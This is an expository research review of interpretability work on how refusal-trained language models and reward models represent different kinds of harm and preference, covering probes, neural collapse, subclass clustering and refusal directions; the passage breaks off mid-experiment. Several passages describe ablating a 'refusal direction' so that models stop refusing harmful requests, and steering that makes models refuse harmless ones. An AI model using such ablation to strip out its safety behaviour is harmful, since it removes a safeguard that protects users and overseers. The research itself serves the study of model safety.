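# How refusal-trained models and reward models represent distinct kinds of harm and preference

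## Coarse training signals and ways to look for finer distinctions

Most chatbots go through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. Many also go through preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in line with those choices. Both methods reduce a complicated human judgement to a simple label. The label records that a request should be declined or that one answer is better than another, but not what kind of harm the request involves or why the answer is better.

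A *coarse signal* is a label or comparison that gives the same value to cases people would distinguish. The kinds of case it groups together, such as fraud and weapons under "harmful", are its *subclasses*. The question is whether a network trained on such a signal still separates the subclasses internally, and whether its decisions depend on that separation. This matters in practice because a developer may later want the model to answer some questions about firearms while still refusing to help with fraud, and that change might be easier if the network already separates the two.

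In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave harmful prompts from a standard test set to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba with public weights. Of its 91 refusals, 87 opened with "I'm sorry, but I", and prompts about fraud, malware and physical harm all drew that opening. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to predict the kind of harm from the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, using a different set of harmful prompts with ten harm labels. On 982 held-out prompts, the classifier scored 0.937 on average, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. With shuffled labels, it scored 0.497. For guns and illegal weapons alone, it scored 0.918. Fraud had no label of its own in that set, so the experiment did not directly test whether the classifier could tell fraud requests from weapons requests.

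The model's internal states therefore differ between kinds of harm even when its refusals are the same. But the classifier already reached 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 processing blocks, before the network has done much with the prompt. Requests about guns contain different words from requests about stolen identities, and a good part of the score may come from those words alone. The score also doesn't show whether the refusals depend on the difference in internal states.

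### What a refusal label and a comparison leave out

The simplest form of refusal training teaches a model to imitate target responses. The developer collects prompts paired with these responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each response more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual training data as a mixture of ordinary prompts with ordinary answers and toxic prompts with refusals. It cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the pairs refusals was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

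Refusals used as training targets can be entirely generic. For its safety dataset, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) drew the target for every harmful query at random from the same 20 templates, such as "I must decline that request," regardless of the kind of harm. Such targets neither reward nor penalise the model for separating fraud from weapons, and a model already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text will have learned a good deal about both subjects.

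Much real safety data is more detailed than this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a safety response into a refusal statement and a rationale. A rationale about identity theft is different training text from one about ammunition, even when the refusal statements are identical. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the older practice as a binary decision to comply or refuse, and shows that it is brittle. Given two prompts asking for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, o3 answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording suggested worse intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI went further and replaced the reward for refusing correctly with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0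 and 1.

That product is still a single number, so a fraud answer and a weapons answer that break the rules equally badly could receive the same score. But each prompt in OpenAI's scheme also belongs to a safety category with its own written policy, and the model learns to reason over that policy before it answers, so training still gives it information about the category. Findings about models that learned from bare refusals may therefore not apply to models trained this way.

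Reward models have the same problem in a cleaner mathematical form. A developer usually starts from a language model and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, adds a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one score:

r = w·h

Here h is the list of numbers that the network computes at the end of the answer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The layer that holds w is the *reward head*. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The loss for one comparison, which training tries to make small, is

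−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it compactly: training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences. Add 100 to every score and the loss stays exactly where it was, so a score means something only beside another score.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. One is short and right, and the other is long and wrong. A reward model built on the Mistral 7B language model scored them 1.23 and −0.92. The gap of 2.15 corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.90 and a loss of about 0.11 (the loss would have been about 2.26 if the annotator had chosen the long answer). The short answer is better on both correctness and brevity, and neither the human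 choice nor the two scores show which of these determined the preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly objects that the loss models the preference label but not the dimensions that decided it or their weights.

Because the reward is r = w·h, where h is an answer's final activation, lowering the loss pushes the preferred answer's h along w and the rejected answer's h the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the score gap and on w. The direction is the same whether the answer was preferred for its correctness or its brevity. If the final activations still separate these two reasons, the separation must come from how the earlier layers process different texts.

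A large dataset carries more information than a single comparison. If it includes pairs in which a long correct answer beats a short wrong one, training can determine roughly how much each quality should count. How much of this information the network represents separately, and how much it merges into a general representation of "better", is an empirical question.

### Tools for looking inside

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes for a token at one layer, or step, of its processing. The list has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the most common way to find a direction, which is to take the difference between the average activations for two groups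 of prompts.

The choice of groups determines what the direction means. Comparing prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers gives a *refusal direction*. Adding or subtracting one such direction can strongly change how often a model refuses. Comparing harmful with harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them, gives a *harmfulness direction*. The two groups must otherwise be alike, or the direction will also reflect differences in topic, length or style. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) addressed this by matching a request to claim someone's tax refund using a stolen ID with a question about filing for one's own refund correctly.

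*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change). It tests what information a weighted sum of those activations can extract. The classifier in the Qwen example was a linear probe. Because a probe can fit chance patterns in the data, careful researchers train a second one on random labels and compare the two.

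Probes and cosines do not change what the network computes. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations to test how behaviour changes. *Ablation* subtracts the part of each activation that lies along a direction, to test what depends on it. Both interventions can disturb more than the experimenter intended, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

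These methods all start from a distinction the researcher already has in mind, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned set. Researchers then inspect the text that activates a feature to guess what it stands for. These guesses need checking, and features sometimes duplicate or absorb one another.

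### Decodable, distinct, used

These tools support three different claims, which people tend to conflate when they discuss "what the model knows". A distinction is *decodable* if someone can read it from the activations. It is *distinct* if it has its own direction, so that, for example, the vectors for fraud and weapons differ by more than noise. It is *used* if the model's decision depends on it.

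In an invented example, a network's activations have three coordinates, and each kind of request has one typical activation. The network's score is the first coordinate, and the network refuses when the score exceeds 1. A researcher's probe computes the second coordinate minus the third.

| Request | Activation | Score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
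| Weapons | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 |

Since the benign activation is zero, the two harm directions are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. The probe separates the two harms perfectly despite this high similarity, so the cosine alone doesn't show that the network lumps them together. Their representations are distinct and decodable, but the scorer doesn't use the difference and gives both harms a 2.

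Ablation confirms that the score does not depend on the direction the probe relies on, (0, 1, −1). Removing that direction makes fraud and weapons both (2, 0.5, 0.5), so no probe can separate them, but each still scores 2.

The conclusion changes if the score is instead the first coordinate plus half of the probe's value. Fraud then scores 2.5 and weapons 1.5, and the network still refuses both. The score now uses the distinction, but an experimenter who only counts refusals would miss this, because the ablation moves both scores to 2 and leaves the number of refusals unchanged. In a reward model, the same ablation would visibly change the output, because the output is the score itself.

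The information a probe can recover from a trained network may differ from the information the network's output depends on. In controlled tests with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the network's answer, although probes could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but those activations no longer influenced the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence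 that the information is absent.

An ablation that has no effect also does not prove that the removed information was unused. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold the same information in several places, or reach the same output by another path, so that removing one copy changes nothing. The three-coordinate network has no spare copies, but real networks often might.

Park and colleagues did a calculation similar to the three-coordinate one on three real models, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of eleven categories and a general one from prompts pooled across the categories, then subtracted from each category's direction the part along the general one. They call the remainder the *category residual*. In the toy network, the general direction would be (2, 0.5, 0.5), the average of the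 two harms, and the residual for fraud would be (0, 0.5, −0.5), which points in the same direction as the probe.

Adding a residual to a harmless request would not change the toy scorer's judgement of it. In real models, the effect ranged from almost none to large, depending on the category and on which judgement the researchers asked about. In Qwen2.5, adding the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model labelled potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1.0% of harmless instructions under the same kind of steering. The residual for illegal activity raised the harmful label by just 5.1 points but produced refusals in 7.1% of cases. A claim that a model uses a distinction therefore needs to specify which of the model's decisions the distinction affects.

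The same experiments show that analysing a single layer can miss effects that appear in later ones. The researchers constructed each residual to be perpendicular to the general harmfulness direction at the layer where they added it. In later layers, most residuals still moved the activations towards that direction, and by more than random perpendicular directions did. The toy network can't show this effect because it has no later layers. In a real network, a final scorer that depends only on general harmfulness could still respond to the difference between fraud and weapons, because the layers in between had converted some of that difference into general harmfulness.

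## Experiments in which the hidden subclasses are known

In a chat model, the wording of the prompts and earlier training on ordinary text make it hard to tell what a coarse training signal alone preserves. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can take photographs with detailed labels, merge some of the labels, and train a new network from random weights on the merged ones. The researcher then knows exactly which distinctions the training signal left out, and can use the detailed labels to check whether the network's activations still contain them. One well-known finding suggests that the activations should not contain these distinctions.

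### Neural collapse

Training a classifier often continues after the network gets every training example right. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that in this late phase, the last-layer activations of examples with the same label converge to nearly the same point. They called this *neural collapse*. Last-layer activations are the inputs to the final linear layer, like h in a reward model.

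The usual measure, NC1, compares the spread within labels with the spread between them:

NC1 = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of labels, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around the average for their own label, and Σ_B is the covariance of those averages around the overall average. † denotes the pseudo-inverse (roughly, division for matrices), and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When each activation is a single number, NC1 is the within-label variance divided by C times the between-label variance.

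Suppose one label covers cats and ships and another covers deer and trucks, with average activations of 1 and −1, so the between-label variance is 1. If the activations under each label have a standard deviation of 0.05, the within-label variance is 0.0025 and NC1 is about 0.0013. At complete collapse, every cat and ship has the same activation, so no classifier can tell cats from ships using the activations.

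Theory seems to support the same conclusion. Many proofs of neural collapse use the *unconstrained features model*, which treats each last-layer activation as a free variable that training can set to any value. This model leaves out the photographs, so the labels alone determine the outcome. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) included the data in their analysis of a three-layer network. They proved that the network approximately satisfies NC1 whenever the training loss and its gradient are both small.

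Subclasses can remain separable when collapse is only approximate. In the one-number example, the cats could lie close to 1.05 and the ships close to 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.005 within each. NC1 would still be about 0.0013, but a threshold at 1 would separate cats from ships almost perfectly. With more dimensions, subclasses could also be far apart in a direction in which the label averages do not differ. This would not raise NC1 at all, because the pseudo-inverse removes every such direction.

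Many networks also remain far from collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is much harder to classify.

### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for subclasses in the variation that remains after collapse. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the five merged labels until well after it stopped making errors on the training set. NC1 for the five labels fell during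 training, as expected under neural collapse.

The researchers computed the average squared distance between the activations of every pair of the original ten classes. Partway through training, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each original class, although the network was trained on only five labels. After training accuracy reached 100%, the two clusters under each label drew together but did not merge completely. At the end of training, two cats were still closer to each other on average than a cat was to a ship. The same pattern was visible after 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

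The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels:

1. They took the training photographs under one merged label and used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, to reduce their activations to two dimensions.
2. They split those points into two clusters with a standard clustering algorithm, and did the same for the other four labels. This gave ten reconstructed labels.
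3. They trained a linear classifier to predict the reconstructed labels from the full activations, and tested it on new photographs with the original ten labels.

The classifier was right on more than 93% of the test photographs, about the same as a linear classifier trained on the true labels or a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. The researchers helped the procedure by specifying two clusters per label and by matching clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best score. Neither choice provides much information about which cluster an individual photograph belongs in.

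This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because the distinction between cats and ships was prominent enough for clustering to find it without the fine labels. A probe trained on those labels can pick out even a faint distinction among many others. The clustering result still shows only that the classes are decodable and distinct. The network did not need to distinguish cats from ships to produce its five-way output.

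Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two to give 20 labels with no visible difference between the halves. The activations again moved towards ten clusters first, and traces of the ten-class structure remained at the end. So the labels affect the final arrangement but do not fully determine it.

Merged classes stay more distinct when they are less alike. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, sorts its 100 classes into 20 official groups of similar things. When the researchers trained on those groups, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped in the activations, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from bicycles. When they grouped the classes at random, the classes within each group separated much better. By analogy, a model trained on a single "harmful" label might distinguish fraud from weapons more easily than one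 kind of fraud from another.

The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design. Its strength also depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a much simpler network. Its inputs come from four Gaussian clusters whose mean vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. Two clusters are labelled +1 and two are labelled −1. The network has one hidden layer and outputs the unweighted sum of the hidden activations. After a set number of training steps, two inputs from the same cluster have, with high probability, hidden activations far closer together than two inputs from different clusters with the same label.

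The output in this theorem is a single number, as in a reward model, and the hidden layer still separates the two clusters behind each label. But the theorem applies only when the output weights never change, there is no weight decay, and the number of training examples is tiny compared with the number of input dimensions. One setting that meets these conditions has d^0.32 examples for d dimensions, or about 83 examples when d is a million. The loss function also resembles the usual logistic loss only while the outputs are small. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the clusters survived 1,000 epochs, though it does explain how they can form.

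Later work suggests that coarse labels can reorganise a network's activations as well as compress them. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on as few as eight broad classes of ImageNet photographs. They compared the networks' similarities among 1,854 kinds of object with human similarity judgements. The eight-class network matched people better than a network trained on 1,000 classes did for 82% of the objects. However, keeping broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles apart raises a network's score on this comparison, and they did not test whether the network could still tell apart the classes inside each label.

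### Using the clusters to repair a classifier

If subclasses form visible clusters, a developer can look for them without knowing in advance what they are. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to find groups on which a classifier performs badly. Its method, GEORGE, first trains an ordinary classifier on the coarse labels and clusters the last-layer activations within each label. It then trains a second classifier to minimise the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples.

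One test used photographs of land birds and water birds, 95% of which showed the bird against its usual background. The ordinary classifier was 97.3% accurate overall but only 63.3% accurate on its worst subclass. GEORGE raised worst-subclass accuracy to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 95.7%. On photographs of faces labelled "blond" or "not blond", where men made up only 6% of the blond faces, GEORGE raised worst-subclass accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%. The same retraining method reached 89.3% with the true subclass labels, so the clusters had missed much of the useful subclass information.

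The quality of the clusters explains a good part of that gap. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered activations from a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, the share of members who were blond men rose to 93% and worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the classifier's own activations gave better results than the pretrained network's. A model trained on coarse labels may distinguish subclasses well enough to help improve accuracy on them later, but less well than another model does.

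On images of skin lesions, retraining with GEORGE did not noticeably improve the classifier, but in 70% of runs its clustering step found a group of benign lesions that nobody had labelled as a separate subclass. At least 77% of the images in that cluster had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. The classifier scored 0.957 overall but only 0.875 for the lesions that needed a biopsy, on the same kind of ranking score as the Qwen probe's.

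Sohoni and colleagues also explain why it should be possible to find the subclasses on which a classifier does poorly. A classifier's prediction depends only on the last-layer activations, so if two subclasses under one label had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would be right equally often on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies a difference in the activations, and a larger gap in accuracy implies more separation. But separation does not imply a difference in accuracy, since Yang and colleagues found clear separation between subclasses that the network classified equally well.

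### When subclasses do collapse

The clearest losses of subclass information come from *supervised contrastive learning*. This method directly pulls together the activations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels, rather than training the network to predict labels. When the training objective reaches its minimum, all training examples with the same label map to a single point.

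Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, animal and vehicle. They then froze it and trained a linear probe to predict the ten original classes. The probe scored 51.8%, compared with 77.6% for a probe on a contrastive network trained without labels, so in this case training with coarse labels left less usable detail than training with none. Adding training terms that preserve differences within a label raised the score to 79.1%.

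Even 51.8% is far from complete collapse. If all animals shared one point and all vehicles another, a probe could get at most one animal class and one vehicle class right, or 20% of a balanced test set. The loss of detail was smaller on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official groups, where the probe scored 56.1% and the repaired version 65.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the number of labels, since fewer coarse classes make collapse easier. Refusal training is close to the animal and vehicle case, which has only two labels.

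Whether subclasses collapse also depends on which solution training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, proved for a linear model that many solutions minimise the supervised contrastive loss. All of them collapse the training examples, but some still separate the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly. With the smallest-weight solution, no linear classifier can predict the subclass of new examples from the model's activations better than chance.

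In their experiments, training ended close to the collapsed solution. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 groups and repeatedly tested how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 classes. Class accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. Final class accuracy was 26.1%, not far above the 20% that complete collapse would allow. Adding a contrastive loss that ignores labels raised it to 41.4%.

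As in the five-label experiment, the structure of the inputs appeared first and the structure of the labels later. The outcomes differ because contrastive training then removed much of the early structure. Xue and colleagues conjecture that this happens because gradient descent tends towards simpler solutions. Their score of 26.1% is far below the 56.1% that Chen and colleagues obtained on the same 20 groups with a different training procedure, so the details of training matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives settings of the loss that keep some variation within each label.

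### Why a single score need not erase detail

An ordinary coarse label does not ask for collapse in the same way. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows this by splitting the loss for fine labels into two parts. For a photograph of a cat,

−log p(cat) = −log p(cat or ship) − log p(cat, given cat or ship)

If the network assigns 0.6 to cat and 0.3 to ship, the two terms are about 0.11 and 0.41. Training on the merged label uses only the first term, which does not depend on how well the network tells cats from ships.

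A reward model has a similar freedom, and the gradient shows where it lies. The loss is L = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = w·h₁ − w·h₂ is the score gap between the preferred answer (h₁) and the rejected one (h₂). Its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), and the derivative of Δ with respect to h₁ is w, so

∂L/∂h₁ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) w  and  ∂L/∂h₂ = (1 − σ(Δ)) w

Both gradients are parallel to w. For the two answers about mitochondria, where σ(Δ) was about 0.90, each is about 0.10 times as long as w.

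Any activation can be written as h = a + u, where a lies along w and u is perpendicular to w. The score is w·h = w·a, because w·u = 0, so changing u doesn't change the score or the loss. If h has 4,096 entries, u can vary in 4,095 dimensions, and two answers with the same score can differ in any of them. In the three-coordinate network described earlier, w was (1, 0, 0) and the difference between fraud and weapons lay along (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to w.

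Supervised contrastive learning has no such protected directions. The loss that Chen and colleagues analyse includes a term proportional to |h₁ − h₂|² for two examples with the same label. The gradient of this term with respect to h₁ is proportional to h₁ − h₂, so if a cat and a ship share a label and differ only along u, the gradient lies along u.

In practice, detail sometimes survives in perpendicular directions. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match images of organisms with the names of their species and wider biological groups. After extensive training, differences in appearance within a species remained in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. However, species and group names carry more structure than a yes-or-no label, so the result may not transfer to refusal training.

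The gradient argument gives no guarantee either, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the activations themselves. All examples share those weights. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation for input x with respect to the weights. After a small training step of size η on x, the activation for another input x′ changes by approximately

−η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂h

The gradient at the end of this expression is parallel to w, but multiplying it by the two matrices can turn it in almost any direction. A step that raises one answer's score can therefore change the part of every activation that is perpendicular to w, including that answer's own. The loss will not correct this change if it brings the activations for fraud and weapons closer together.

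Weight decay adds a more consistent pressure. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that the loss does not maintain shrinks toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, such a weight loses 0.005% of its value per step and falls to about 37% of its original value after 20,000 steps. The unconstrained features model is an extreme version of this, in which the penalty applies to the activations themselves. Since |h|² = |a|² + |u|², u adds to the penalty without reducing the loss, so its best value is zero.

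Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues found this kind of collapse in networks trained to predict numbers (*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, 2024). In two of their six datasets, the networks predicted a single number, either a car's speed from camera images or a person's age from a photograph. With weight decay, the last-layer activations collapsed towards the line through w, so two faces with the same predicted age would have nearly the same activation, whatever else distinguished them. The collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it.

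In a follow-up, *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and greater depth could also cause collapse, even with little or no weight decay. Removing weight decay is therefore not a complete safeguard. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found the same pattern below the last layer, so the lost detail may be missing there too. These studies measured how much variation remained, but did not test whether it still separated subclasses, as it did in the five-label experiment. Their networks also learned to predict numerical targets rather than to match human comparisons, so the results show what can happen with a single-number output but do not establish what happens in a typical reward model.

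### What is different about language models

The ResNet-18 in the five-label experiment had to form its ten clusters while learning from five labels. A language model has usually learned most distinctions between subclasses before coarse training begins. Predicting the next word takes different knowledge in a text about ammunition than in one about stolen identities, so pretraining directly rewards a network for separating the two. It is still unclear whether coarse training, which is much shorter than pretraining, removes that separation. Researchers can test this by comparing checkpoints from before and after safety training.

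Collapse in a language model also involves a different kind of label, the token that follows each context. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured neural collapse in hundreds of language models and found that it emerged in larger models and with longer training. Nearly all the Qwen refusals described earlier began with the same words, so prompts about fraud and weapons usually had the same next token. Collapse would tend to bring their last-layer activations together at the end of the prompt. Their activations in earlier layers would be more likely to stay distinct, because the model also uses those activations to produce the rest of its reply.

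Refusal training also mixes in ordinary questions and answers, such as how to file a tax refund or store a hunting rifle. Answering these questions requires the weights that separate those subjects, so the loss on ordinary answers helps maintain those weights against weight decay. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no such second task, so it is probably at greater risk of gradually losing detail the longer it trains.

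## Comparing refusal directions across eleven kinds of request

A refusal-trained model might have one mechanism for refusing every kind of request, or several mechanisms that produce similar replies. To look for separate mechanisms, researchers can compute a refusal direction for each kind of request and measure the angles between the directions. They made this comparison after an earlier experiment found that a single direction was enough to switch refusals on and off.

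### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with public weights and 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from harmful and harmless instructions and kept the one that affected refusals most while changing little else. Ablating this direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

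The method worked in all five model families tested, which is strong evidence about control. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work beyond English to 14 languages.

But the result doesn't show whether the models represent different kinds of harm separately. The 100 harmful test requests covered ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm, and the main results pool them. The direction also came from a mixture of harmful requests, and averaging over a mixture tends to cancel whatever is specific to one kind of harm.

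One direction can control every refusal in a network that represents the harms differently. In the three-coordinate network from earlier, ablating the scoring direction, (1, 0, 0), turns fraud into (0, 1, 0) and weapons into (0, 0, 1). Both scores fall to 0 and the network answers both requests, but the probe can still distinguish them.

Arditi and colleagues also note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The model refused the harmful instructions they used, so the contrast could not separate harm from refusal. Finding one direction that controls refusal also does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different, gradient-based method and found several independent directions, which form what they call concept cones.

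### Eleven sets of requests

In 2026, a group of researchers compared refusal directions for eleven kinds of request in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. The requests came from four public benchmarks:

- WildGuardMix supplied one set, of harmful requests of many kinds.
- SorryBench supplied four: hate speech, help with crimes or torts, potentially inappropriate topics, and professional advice that a chatbot is not qualified to give.
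- CoCoNot supplied five. One contains requests that raise safety concerns. The other four contain requests that treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, have no determinable answer, or ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing audio.
- XSTest supplied one, of unsafe requests. Its benign prompts include some that merely sound unsafe, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

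For each kind of request, the researchers took 32 requests that a model should not simply answer and 32 benign ones, then subtracted the benign group's average activation from the other group's. This gave eleven directions per model and 55 pairs to compare.

In Gemma, the cosines between pairs of refusal directions range from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. About a third lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A clustering method split the directions into two groups. One contains the directions from the seven sets that concern safety or content policy, and the other contains those from the four CoCoNot sets about what the model can't do or can't understand. The published cosines average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the capability group and 0.42 between the two groups.

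The refusal directions differ most clearly between requests the model shouldn't answer and requests it can't answer. Directions for different kinds of harm are much more similar. Those for hate speech and for crimes or torts have a cosine of 0.92, the highest of the 55 pairs. The comparison can't distinguish fraud from weapons, because the crimes-or-torts set merges 19 narrower SorryBench categories.

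### What the shared baseline adds

The angle between two refusal directions depends on the benign baseline subtracted from each, as well as on the two kinds of request being compared. Ten of the eleven sets drew their benign prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool, and subtracting the same vector from two unrelated vectors makes the results look related.

A short calculation, which is not the researchers' own, shows how large this effect can be. Let f and g be the average activations for two kinds of refused request, and b the average for the benign prompts. Suppose that all three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so that the two kinds of request have nothing in common. The two directions are f − b and g − b, and their dot product is

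(f − b)·(g − b) = f·g − f·b − b·g + b·b = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

Each direction has length √2, so the cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The whole of it comes from b.

If two directions are equally long and have a cosine of 0.5, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, with a 60° angle at b. The two kinds of refused request are then as far from each other as each is from the benign prompts. Hate speech and crime have a cosine of 0.92, so if their directions are equally long, they are about 40% as far from each other as each is from the benign prompts. A typical cosine of 0.57 is close to 0.5, so it is little evidence that two kinds of refusal share anything.

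The choice of benign prompts may have raised the cosines in another way. The SorryBench and CoCoNot sets compare refused requests from one benchmark with benign requests from another, so their directions may partly capture differences in writing style between the benchmarks. In the WildGuardMix and XSTest sets, both kinds of request come from the same benchmark. Their directions have an average cosine of 0.18 with the four capability directions, compared with 0.51 for the other five safety directions.

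CoCoNot's safety set also shows the influence of its source benchmark. The researchers point out that it falls in the safety group, so the clusters don't simply reproduce the benchmarks. But its average cosine with the four capability sets, which also come from CoCoNot, is 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the SorryBench sets. Pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, as Park and colleagues do, would have removed much of this ambiguity.

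The shared baseline doesn't explain why some pairs of directions are much closer than others. The directions for hate speech, crimes or torts, and incomplete requests all use the same benign pool, but hate speech has a cosine of 0.92 with crimes or torts and 0.42 with incomplete requests. The differences between pairs are therefore more informative than the overall level of the cosines.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences either. The researchers repeatedly drew 32 prompts per side from the same set and compared the resulting directions. The average cosine for individual categories was between 0.97 and 0.99. Overlap between samples could have raised some of these averages, since any two samples of 32 from the 50 hate-speech prompts share at least 14. But the crimes-or-torts set is large enough for samples that don't overlap, and its average was also 0.99. So even the hate-speech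 and crime directions, which have a cosine of 0.92, differ by more than the choice of prompts would produce.

The angles may not measure differences between refusals. In another check, the researchers computed one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from benign requests that it refused by mistake, comparing each group with benign requests that it answered. If both directions mainly captured the act of refusing, they should have been similar, but their cosine was about 0.10. The direction from mistaken refusals was noisier, with an average cosine of 0.77 between repeated estimates, but that much noise would not explain such a low cosine. The researchers concluded that the usual direction reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests rather than refusal in general.

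The eleven directions are therefore good evidence that the model represents the kinds of request differently just before it replies, but weaker evidence that it has different ways of deciding to refuse.

### Topic and reason

The eleven sets also differ in subject matter, and even a network that had never learned to refuse would represent a request for a stock tip differently from an insult. To check for this, the researchers had a language model label the topic of every refused request, with the request's set hidden, and then merged the labels into 18 topics. The largest topic, violence and weapons, accounted for 12% of the requests. Politics and law appeared in all eleven sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten.

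This rules out the simplest explanation, that each set covers a topic no other set does. Topic could still have an effect, because two sets can cover the same topics in different proportions. Sets with matching topics can also differ in wording, length and format.

In a second experiment, the researchers took the 32 refused requests used to build a direction and had a language model rewrite them to keep the same topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the direction from the new versions, added it to Gemma's activations, and counted the reasons Gemma gave when refusing 50 harmful requests.

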